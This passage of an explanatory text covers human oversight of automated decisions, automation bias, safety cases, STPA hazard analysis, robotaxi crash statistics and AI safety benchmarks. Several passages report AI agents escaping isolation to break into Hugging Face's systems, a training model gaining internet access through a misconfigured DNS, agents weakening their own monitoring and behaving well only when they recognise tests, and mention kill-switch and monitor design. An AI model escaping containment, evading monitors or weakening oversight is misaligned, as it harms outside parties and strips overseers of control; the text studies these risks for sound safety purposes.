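- **Information:** the facts behind each refusal, and the kinds of case the system tends to get wrong.
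- **Competence:** enough knowledge of the rules to reach a decision without the system.
- **Time:** long enough to read the file.
- **Authority:** permission to overturn a refusal without a manager holding it against them.
- **A working means to intervene:** a button that actually restores the payment.

An overseer who lacks even one of these may be unable to use the rest. The pilots of the two Boeing 737 MAX planes that crashed had authority over their aircraft. But the designers believed that one of the automatic systems could not fail, so they left it out of the manual and nobody trained the pilots to override it (Shneiderman, 2020, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*).

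### Automation and control on separate axes

Engineers long treated automation and human control as opposite ends of one scale. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank listed ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. Shneiderman replaced the scale with two axes, one for automation and one for human control, and illustrated them with four ways of giving a patient pain relief.

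| | Low human control | High human control |
|---|---|---|
| **Low automation** | A drip releases a fixed amount of morphine | The patient squeezes a trigger for each dose, with a lockout of 6 to 10 minutes to prevent overdoses |
| **High automation** | A machine chooses the dose from body sensors, which can't measure how much pain the patient feels | The patient squeezes a trigger, software works out a safe dose and explains any limit, and a hospital centre monitors hundreds of devices |

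Shneiderman usually favours designs with high automation and high human control, but he makes exceptions. An airbag has to inflate before anyone could approve it, and pianists want to play the music themselves. Too much human control can also be deadly, so aircraft have an interlock that prevents pilots from engaging reverse thrust until a landing-gear sensor shows that the plane is on the ground.

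The pain-relief device can combine high automation with high control because the patient decides when to ask for relief and the machine sets the dose. Combining them is harder when a person has to approve every decision, since more automation means more decisions to check. Shneiderman's model also has no objective measure of automation or control, and he concedes that it remains difficult to stop people from losing skills they no longer use and to keep their attention from drifting when they have little to do.

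### What automation leaves for people

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) traced both problems to how designers divide work between operators and machines. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate everything they can, which leaves operators to do the remaining tasks, monitor the machine, and take over when it fails.

An operator who takes over from an automated system needs skills that fade without practice, and usually has to take over when something has gone wrong and the work demands more skill than usual. The operator also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn this, but someone responding to an alarm has no time to do so.

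Monitoring is no easier, as experiments have shown that even highly motivated people can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but somebody has to notice if it breaks. Making operators log the readings doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is poorly placed to judge those decisions.

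Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for part of each shift, or practise on a simulator. She also wanted computers to make decisions by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even where this is less efficient. She thought only a reliable automatic response could handle failures that unfold within seconds. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

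Her evidence came mainly from industrial plants and cockpits. The half-hour limit may not apply to a caseworker, who works through a steady supply of files rather than watching a dial that doesn't move. Her argument about skill applies better outside those settings. Detection fell among Polish colonoscopists after they began using AI, as we would expect if she is right, although that study could not establish the cause.

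### When a reviewer adds errors

Suppose the benefits system gets 400 of 10,000 decisions wrong. A caseworker reviews all 10,000, corrects half of the errors and wrongly overrides 3 per cent of the 9,600 correct decisions. That leaves 200 of the original errors and adds 288 new ones, so the total rises from 400 to 488.

Let $e$ be the system's error rate, $d$ the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and $f$ the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overrides. The error rate after review is

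$$e(1-d)+(1-e)f,$$

which is lower than $e$ only if

$$\frac{d}{f}>\frac{1-e}{e}.$$

In the example, the right-hand side is 24, but the caseworker's ratio is only $0.5/0.03\approx16.7$. The requirement becomes stricter as the system improves.

| System's error rate | Ratio $d/f$ the reviewer must exceed | Highest tolerable $f$ if the reviewer corrects half the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 5.6% |
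| 4% | 24 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.05% |

A reviewer is useful only when more than half of their changes are right, and here 200 out of 488 are. The same caseworker would have been useful with a system that was wrong 10 per cent of the time.

This calculation counts all errors equally. If the corrected errors are mostly wrong refusals and the new ones are mostly overpayments, the office may still want the review. The review reduces total harm if each corrected error is more than 1.44 times as harmful as each new one.

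Reviewing fewer cases can also help. Suppose the system can pick out 1,000 doubtful cases that contain 300 of its 400 errors. At the same rates, the caseworker corrects 150 errors and introduces 21, so the total number of errors falls to 271 with a tenth of the work. This assumes that the caseworker is as accurate on doubtful cases as on others, which is optimistic if the cases that are hard for the system are also hard for people.

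### Deferring too much and too little

*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny, lowers $d$. *Algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine, raises $f$.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20 per cent right and the most experienced 46 per cent. The study did not compare these results with readings made without suggestions, so part of the drop in accuracy may reflect help from the right suggestions rather than harm from the wrong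 ones.

Training does not remove the problem. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. Those who received errors in three cases scored about 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for those who received none. In both studies, researchers planted errors more often than a good system would make them, and no patient's health was at stake.

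The researchers also knew the right answers because they had planted the errors. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that outside a trial, it can be hard to establish that an overseer was wrongly influenced, because a developer and the organisation using its system may disagree about what a fair outcome is. According to the paper, expert testimony is the only workable proof for now.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, examines whether overseers prevent discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers against the clock and decide how much of a loan to repay. They used the results to train two kinds of model to predict performance. The "fair" models ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic"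 models used both and favoured men strongly and Germans more mildly.

The researchers then recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals and randomly gave each a fair model, a generic model or no model. Participants chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants, and were each paid according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers told those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

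The professionals nonetheless followed the generic model as readily as the fair one, though they followed neither closely. Even when a model strongly favoured one applicant, they chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time, barely more often than chance. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion. The models still affected gender bias. Professionals without a model tended to favour women, but this bias disappeared with the fair model and became a bias against women with the generic one. The fair model did not reduce nationality bias, and people's own preferences influenced their choices as much with a model as without one.

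An overseer can disregard most of a system's advice and still pass on its bias, because a small influence in the same direction adds up over thousands of decisions. The stakes in the study were only a few euros and the applicants were described by short lists of characteristics, so the size of the effect in a real bank is uncertain.

People deferred more in a University of Washington experiment, described in HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Participants chose among candidates, four of whom were equally qualified, and their choices reflected the racial bias in simulated AI suggestions. They may have deferred more because equal qualifications left them little else to base a choice on, whereas the applicants in the European study differed in education, income and interview score.

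In follow-up interviews, 13 of the European professionals said they would put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted guidance on when to override the system and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. A longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), recommends moving from lone reviewers to a system of oversight that would monitor outcomes, let reviewers record their reasons for overriding, and show them data on their own biases.

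### Can oversight make a bad system look acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. Green argued that ineffective oversight can be worse than none, because it legitimises flawed systems and lets the agency and its supplier shift blame onto the official who signs off each decision. The agency can also answer criticism of the system by pointing to that official. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and would then put both to democratic review.

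In a policy brief, Walter (2023) similarly argues for using human overseers only where there is proof that they prevent harm. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* gives examples of successful oversight, in which safety drivers took over from autonomous cars in danger and child welfare experts corrected faulty algorithmic advice. But it also describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard bad recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The article concludes that the law should require tests of oversight, which is close to Green's position.

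Another reply is that there are reasons besides accuracy to involve a person. *Better together* links human oversight to fairness, in which it includes accountability and empathy. In a case study of lending, the German research institute HIIG finds human judgement indispensable in ambiguous cases. A claimant may reasonably want to explain a missed deadline to someone who can make an exception, even if the error rate stays the same. This is a good argument for oversight by officials who have the time and authority to change a decision, but it doesn't justify oversight at the agency Green has in mind, where the official has neither and is there mainly to take the blame.

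### Overseeing fast and numerous agents

*Human-controllable AI* (2025) gives the example of trading algorithms that could destabilise a market before their human overseers can react, making the overseers' authority meaningless. AI agents, which carry out long tasks by taking actions on computers, can be fast and numerous. If 1,000 agents each take one action a minute and a person needs 30 seconds to check an action, checking every action would take 500 people.

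Most oversight then has to come from limits set in advance, automatic monitors and a way to stop the agents. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. TechSpot reports estimates that monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

The same arithmetic applies to monitors as to the caseworker. Suppose one job in 10,000 goes wrong, and a monitor catches 90 per cent of bad jobs but also flags 1 per cent of sound ones. Out of 10,000 jobs, it will raise about 100 alarms, and only about one will be real. Staff who investigate each alarm will soon expect alarms to be false. A rule that stops every flagged job will interrupt about 100 sound jobs for each bad one it stops.

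OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's arrangements for stopping agents. Its Control Room system can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every job has an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that number is still authorised before producing more output. The delay comes from temporarily storing authorisations to cope with the volume of requests. If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests.

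This mechanism does not depend on the code of the job it stops, which matters because AI agents have sometimes weakened their own monitoring. But the 35 seconds begin only after a person or another system has noticed a problem and decided to act. If that takes ten minutes, the 1,000 agents in the example take 10,000 actions before the stop instruction and up to about 580 after it. Cutting the 35 seconds to zero, as OpenAI plans, would therefore help much less than detecting problems faster. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company has not published how often it has used the system or how many stops were false alarms.

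### Whether people should hand over decisions

If a system becomes much more accurate than its overseers, the review calculation seems to favour removing them. That idea caused a public dispute in November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. They argue that it would be irrational or even unethical to refuse to hand over control when AI is demonstrably better at curing diseases or preventing disasters.

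Mills also cited a February interview in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that in safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei also said that people would want to stay in charge of many decisions even if their involvement made those decisions worse.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that curing cancer in exchange for all human agency and control would be "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

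Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. In the post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he argued that the case against autocracy applies equally to government by AI, because legitimacy and self-determination matter more than efficiency. He accused the Axios report of confusing government by AI with AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. Axios stood by its reporting. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, observes that the rivals' positions may be closer than their rhetoric suggests. Amodei complained that competitors who promise human control are building much the same products.

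The distinction between tasks and government is useful because the review calculation needs an agreed definition of an error. People agree that a car crash is an error, but they disagree about whether a tax rise is one, and in a democracy they are entitled to change their minds. The distinction is less secure over time because, if Bainbridge is right about skills, people who hand over one task after another may lose the knowledge needed to take any of them back. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. Such a society could still hold elections but be unable to judge what its machines were doing.

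Bryson and Theodorou (2019), in *How Society Can Maintain Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence*, are more confident that people can keep control, and argue that engineers already know how. Designers can build a system from separate modules, restrict what each module can learn and access, and log what the system perceives and does. The logs only have to be good enough to establish what went wrong and who was responsible. Nobody has to understand every internal step, just as a company's auditors don't need to understand its employees' brains. They note that after fatal accidents involving driverless cars, newspapers could report within a week what the car had perceived and done.

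Part of this case is now less convincing. Bryson and Theodorou tried to calm fears of runaway machines by pointing out that a chess program has no access to guns and doesn't represent its own power switch. A general-purpose agent that can write and run code is much harder to confine. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got past restrictions meant to isolate them and broke into another company's systems, those of Hugging Face. Logs and access permissions are still sensible precautions, and Control Room is itself a permission system.

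Bryson and Theodorou thought the harder problem was political. Keeping good records is a design decision. In their account, car makers keep them because regulators hold the industry accountable for deaths, but many other developers face no such pressure. AI companies also operate across borders, beyond the reach of any single government. Bryson and Theodorou particularly opposed making AI systems legal persons. Punishment deters people because they can suffer, but a machine held liable loses nothing, so its owners could use it like a shell company to escape responsibility for what it does.

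## How safety requirements are set and shown to be met

Logs can show why a driverless car hit someone, but only after the crash. Safety engineers try to work out beforehand which harms a system could cause, how rare those harms must be, and what evidence would show that they are rare enough.

Safety requirements start from the *losses* that engineers want to prevent, such as injuries, while other design requirements start from what people need. Engineers first look for *hazards*, which are states of the system that can lead to a loss under some conditions. For each hazard, they set a limit on the *risk*, which combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. They then write *safety requirements*, testable conditions that keep the risk within that limit. The table follows one robotaxi hazard, with illustrative figures.

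| Stage | Robotaxi example |
|---|---|
| Loss | Someone outside the car dies or suffers a serious injury |
| Hazard | The car moves while a person is trapped underneath |
| Limit | At most once in 2 billion miles |
| Requirement | After any collision, the car stays still until it has checked for people underneath, and the check finds at least 95 per cent of them |
| Test | Staged collisions with dummies in many positions |
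| Argument | A document that connects the test results to the limit |
| Monitoring | Staff review every collision on the road and suspend the service if the check misses someone |

The 95 per cent figure is calculated from the limit. Suppose the car hits a pedestrian or cyclist once in 5 million miles, and one such collision in 20 leaves someone underneath. A person is then trapped once in 100 million miles, so the check can miss one trapped person in 20 without exceeding the limit.

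### Accidents in which nothing breaks

All of this depends on somebody thinking of the hazard. Traditional methods look for parts that might fail. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed, looks for commands that would be dangerous in some circumstances, even if every part is working. It has four steps.

First, the analysts define the losses and hazards, as in the table. Second, they draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who or what gives commands and what information comes back. The robotaxi's driving software controls the motor, brakes and steering, and receives data from cameras and other sensors. Remote staff can advise the software and see its video. Managers decide which version of the software goes on the road, and they receive crash reports.

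Third, the analysts consider four ways each command, such as pulling over to the kerb after a collision, could create a hazard.

| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The software gives it in the wrong circumstances | Someone is trapped under the car |
| The software fails to give it | The car blocks an ambulance |
| The timing or order is wrong | The car moves off while a passenger is climbing out |
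| It ends too soon or goes on too long | The car stops halfway across a cycle lane |

Fourth, they work out how each unsafe command could come about. The software commands the car to pull over because a stationary car in a traffic lane is usually dangerous. The cameras track people around the car, as their specification requires, but they can't see beneath it, so the software loses track of a person who falls under the bumper. The motor and steering carry out the command, and the car drags the person along the road even though every component has met its specification. More thorough tests of each component would not have found the fault, because no component was required to detect a person under the car.

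Something similar happened in San Francisco in October 2023. A human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over, a manoeuvre meant as a safety feature. Its software had also misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the harm did not come only from parts working correctly.

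STPA also applies to organisations, because managers can release a new version before the remote staff know its weaknesses. It does not produce probabilities, so somebody still has to decide how rare each hazard must be.

### How safe is safe enough?

British law requires employers to make risks *as low as reasonably practicable*. Since a 1949 court ruling about a mine, this has meant taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. French railway engineers have used the rule that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. Developers of driverless cars often propose that the system should cause fewer harms than human drivers do.

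These rules can conflict. Suppose a town is considering two driverless shuttles for a bus route. The route's trained drivers have 8 serious crashes per 100 million miles, and average motorists in the area have 20.

| | Serious crashes per 100 million miles | Fewer than average motorists? | No worse than the present drivers? | As low as reasonably practicable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle A, with every affordable safeguard | 12 | Yes | No | Yes |
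| Shuttle B, without a sensor that would cut its rate to 4 | 6 | Yes | Yes | Probably not |

An assessor who applies the British rule to each shuttle separately would accept the more dangerous one and reject the safer one. The assessor could avoid this result by treating the current bus drivers as a practicable alternative to shuttle A.

The sensor also shows how the British rule differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. If shuttle B's fleet drives 50 million miles in its lifetime, the sensor prevents one serious crash. Suppose the town values preventing that crash at £2 million and the sensor costs £3 million. A cost-benefit analysis would not justify the sensor, but the British rule would probably require it because £3 million is not grossly more than £2 million.

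The rule that compares a system with average motorists is the most lenient here because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The two comparative rules are also hard to apply to a general-purpose AI agent, which may do things that no person or earlier system has done.

### Safety as a limit or as a cost

A designer who treats safety as a limit chooses the design $x$ with the greatest benefit $B(x)$ among those that keep every risk $r_k(x)$ within its limit $\ell_k$:

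$$\max_x B(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad r_k(x)\le \ell_k\ \text{ for every } k.$$

A designer who treats safety as one more cost puts a price $c_k$ on each risk and subtracts it:

$$\max_x\; B(x)-\sum_k c_k\,r_k(x).$$

Suppose a company must choose a top speed for its delivery robots, and each serious injury counts as a cost of £1.5 million.

| Top speed | Benefit a year | Serious injuries a year | Benefit minus injury cost | The same if customers value deliveries twice as much |
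|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | £4m | 1 | £2.5m | £6.5m |
| 20 mph | £7m | 2 | **£4m** | £11m |
| 25 mph | £9m | 4 | £3m | **£12m** |

At first, a designer would choose 20 mph under either a limit of two injuries a year or a price of £1.5 million per injury. When deliveries become more valuable, the designer who uses a price raises the speed and accepts two more injuries a year. The designer who uses a limit keeps the speed at 20 mph, and pedestrians who get no deliveries have good reason to prefer that. But the limit gives the company no reason to prevent the second injury, even if a £50 reflector would prevent it.

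Britain's safety regulator combines the two approaches. It generally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public as intolerable, and it still expects risks below that limit to be reduced as far as is reasonably practicable.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, the same condition applies during development. The framework sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently", so meeting the condition is a matter of judgement. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject its advice, with oversight from a board committee. The protection therefore depends on whether those leaders would apply the same standard to a model they badly wanted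 to release.

### How much driving proves a car safe

Once there is a numerical limit, the obvious test is to run the system and count the harms. Let $\lambda$ be the harm rate per mile that the assessor wants to rule out. If harms happen independently and at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none in $n$ miles is $e^{-\lambda n}$. For an uneventful run to show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below $\lambda$, this chance must be at most 5 per cent:

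$$e^{-\lambda n}\le 0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 20}{\lambda}\approx\frac{3}{\lambda}.$$

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied this reasoning to the American road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

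This distance is a minimum. A car as safe as human drivers has only a 5 per cent chance of passing the test, and one that is twice as safe has a 22 per cent chance. A single death raises the distance needed to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet with a death rate 20 per cent below that of human drivers would need to drive more than 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that it is safer. A fleet with a 5 per cent lower rate would need 215 billion. Injuries are more common than deaths, so 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough to show a rate below the American average of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

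The formula also works for trials as well as miles. If the robotaxi's check detects the trapped person in all of about 60 staged collisions, engineers can show that it misses fewer than one in 20. Breaking a hazard into steps therefore replaces billions of miles of driving with a few weeks on a test track. But the engineers have to trust their estimates of how often the car hits people and how often someone ends up underneath, and the staged collisions must resemble real ones.

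### What Waymo's record can show

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, about the distance in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation. But its record does not pass that test, which allows no deaths. *Data*, a report on an Arizona news site, describes a fatal crash in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. The Waymo car may not have been to blame, but Kalra and Paddock's benchmark also counts deaths regardless of fault.

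At the national rate, about three deaths would be expected over Waymo's distance, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers could have had only one or two by luck. The Arizona report counts deaths only between June 2025 and May 2026. Even if the one death it counts were the only one in Waymo's whole record, the data would rule out only rates above about 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, and any other death would raise that figure. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to assess fatal crashes separately.

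The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo compares its crashes with the number it would expect from average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 |
| Injury at an intersection, between vehicles | 404 | 15 |
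| Injury when one vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 |

Chance can't plausibly explain the difference between 58 and 3, because the 95 per cent range for Waymo's count of three goes up only to about nine. The smaller improvement in rear-end crashes makes sense, since a robotaxi has less control over the driver behind it.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. It covered about 50 million of Waymo's miles between 2021 and 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. Driverless-car companies must report far smaller bumps than motorists do, so the researchers first judged which crashes a reasonable person would have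 reported to the police. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, only 22 per cent of 736 reported crashes involving automated vehicles qualified. Waymo's injury crash rate was 81 per cent lower than that of human drivers, close to the company's own figure of 82 per cent. Its overall crash rate ranged from 76 per cent lower in Phoenix to 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

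Both comparisons use average drivers in their existing cars. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that expensive new vehicles would crash less than old cars with distracted drivers largely because the new vehicles have automatic emergency braking. In other research, Waymo has compared its software with an alert, sober driver, but nobody has recorded how many miles such drivers cover, so there is no crash rate to compare against. The choice of benchmark matters more to a city that could require better brakes on every car than to one deciding whether robotaxis would make its present streets safer.

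The results also apply only to the conditions in the data. Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, and its five areas get little snow. In May 2026 the company paused its freeway service to improve how its cars handled construction sites. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that overall figures can also serve as publicity that plays down unusual failures and traffic jams. Waymo decides whether its cars are safe enough before releasing each version, using a safety case rather than these figures.

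### The argument for safety

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe safety cases as an established practice in safety-critical industries that has recently entered the debate about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models).

In the robotaxi's safety case, the main claim could be that the car is safe enough to carry passengers on city streets in Phoenix. One supporting claim would be that the car moves with someone underneath at most once in 2 billion miles. That claim would rest on the test results from the 60 staged collisions and the assumption that one collision in 20 traps someone. A critic who thinks the figure is one in five can see which claim would fail, which is much harder with a folder of test reports.

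Developers risk writing safety cases to justify decisions they have already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. An official review found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the hazard, partly because they assumed that a plane with a long service record must be safe.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop and to deploy. In *Safety Cases*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues argue that these explanations would help decision-makers judge safety, but note open questions about how to write and use them.

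OpenAI moved towards safety cases after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable. Developers also have to make the argument for starting a training run before the model it covers exists.

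The guidelines, which do not cover deployment, specify some of the evidence such a case would need. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should use partly trained models to attack their own containment, keep unalterable records of agents' actions, and track whether models recognise that they are being tested. Tracking this matters because if a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, most of the other evidence would be misleading.

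By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release. The company relies on four layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can still prevent or limit the harm. If each layer fails one time in ten and the failures are independent, all four fail together once in 10,000 attempts. But if one attempt in 100 uses a trick that defeats every layer, all four fail together at least once in 100. A convincing safety case therefore needs evidence that a single cause will not disable several layers at once.

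A safety case also needs a reviewer with no stake in its conclusion. An outsider who can read only the finished case can check its logic but can't easily find evidence that the company left out. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the research organisation GovAI, recommends giving independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have to a company's systems, staff and documents. The evaluators would work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and have a clear way to escalate serious concerns. GovAI notes that the heads of frontier AI companies have recently committed to hosting such assessments.

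### Safety benchmarks

Much of the evidence about the safety of AI models comes from benchmarks, which typically send a model a fixed set of dangerous requests and count how many it refuses. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and compares them with methods from safety engineering.

Of the benchmarks examined, 170, or 81 per cent, tested only known risks with predetermined triggers. Another 33 searched for new examples of anticipated risks, and only two looked for unforeseen dangers. Pass or fail rates were the main or only measure in 79 per cent of the benchmarks, although an engineer would also want to know how likely and how severe each failure would be in real use. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels.

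To make refusal rates more informative, Yu and colleagues multiply the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations:

$$\text{calibrated frequency}=(1-\text{refusal rate})\times\text{prevalence}.$$

Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8 per cent of requests about self-harm and 95.1 per cent of those involving hate or toxicity. Hate and toxicity came up nearly three times as often as self-harm in a collection of real conversations. Multiplying each category's failure rate by its frequency gives about 69 failures per million queries for hate and toxicity and 11 for self-harm. This calculation leaves out severity, so the higher figure does not make hateful text the more urgent problem. It also assumes that real requests resemble the test prompts.

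If a model refuses a certain kind of request 97.8 per cent of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who asks 50 times has a 67 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. An Anthropic paper from November argues that refusal rates and single-prompt tests may not show how models behave in real situations, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. For example, a model may refuse at first and then comply after the user gradually changes the context.

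Benchmarks can help show when a new version of a system has become worse at refusing a known kind of request. In a safety case, a benchmark can support claims about how the system responds to that kind of request, but claims about real harm need other evidence, especially because some harms appear only when millions of people use a system.

### Unknown hazards, changing systems and the cost of waiting

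STPA prompts analysts to consider more possibilities, but they may still miss some hazards. OpenAI tightened the isolation of its research systems in August 2026. On 20 September, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a model in training gained limited internet access by exploiting a misconfigured domain name system, which translates names into internet addresses. OpenAI knew that a model might try to get online, but it had missed this route.

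Records of real use include harms from every cause, even causes that nobody imagined. Waymo's injury figures, for example, would include crashes due to a hazard missing from its analysis. But a harm appears in the record only after somebody has suffered it, so these records are no help with a catastrophe that must never happen even once.

Real-world records also become less relevant when a system changes. The reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), points out that Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes. Waymo's software changed over the several years in which its cars drove 271 million miles. They drove about 50 million of those miles in the latest quarter. Over that distance, human drivers would be expected to have about ten crashes with serious injuries but only 0.5 deaths. If a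 new version were as dangerous as human drivers, Waymo would probably notice from the serious injuries within a few months, but it could not tell from deaths alone. Kalra and Paddock recommend regulations that adapt as the technology changes, with pilot studies, scheduled reviews and safety requirements that regulators revise as they learn more.

Demanding more evidence can also lead to deaths. If a driverless car is safer than human drivers but has not yet driven far enough to prove it, keeping it off the road means that people who drive less safely continue to drive instead. At Waymo's reported rates, its cars have about ten fewer crashes with serious injuries per quarter than human drivers would over the same distance. A delay would probably add fewer crashes than that, because robotaxis often drive empty between passengers, and some of those miles replace no human driving.

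Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August, kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, and said that stricter security had caused significant costs and delays. If the delayed models would have helped doctors or scientists, the delays also hurt the people who would have benefited.

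A small trial can often reduce the conflict between being cautious and avoiding delay. Even if a new robotaxi were ten times as dangerous as average human drivers, a trial of one million miles would cause about two serious crashes before the company could stop it. A small trial offers less protection with an AI agent that can break into other companies' computers, because a single escape can harm many people who were never part of the trial. So the case for requiring evidence before a trial begins is much stronger for such agents than for robotaxis.

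## Risks that appear only at the scale of society

A safety case usually covers one system in a stated use, but some harms depend on how many people use a system, how many organisations rely on the same one, what its users do to other people, or how much of society runs without human work. A system can therefore satisfy every user, pass its tests, and still make society less safe.

### Rare events among 800 million users

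According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.15 per cent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* applies this rate to roughly 800 million weekly users, which gives 1.2 million people a week.

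That is not a count of harms caused by ChatGPT, because many of these people would have had suicidal thoughts without a chatbot. Some may have felt better after the conversation, or called a crisis line mentioned in the reply. To count harms, researchers would have to know how the same people would have fared without the chatbot, or with different replies.

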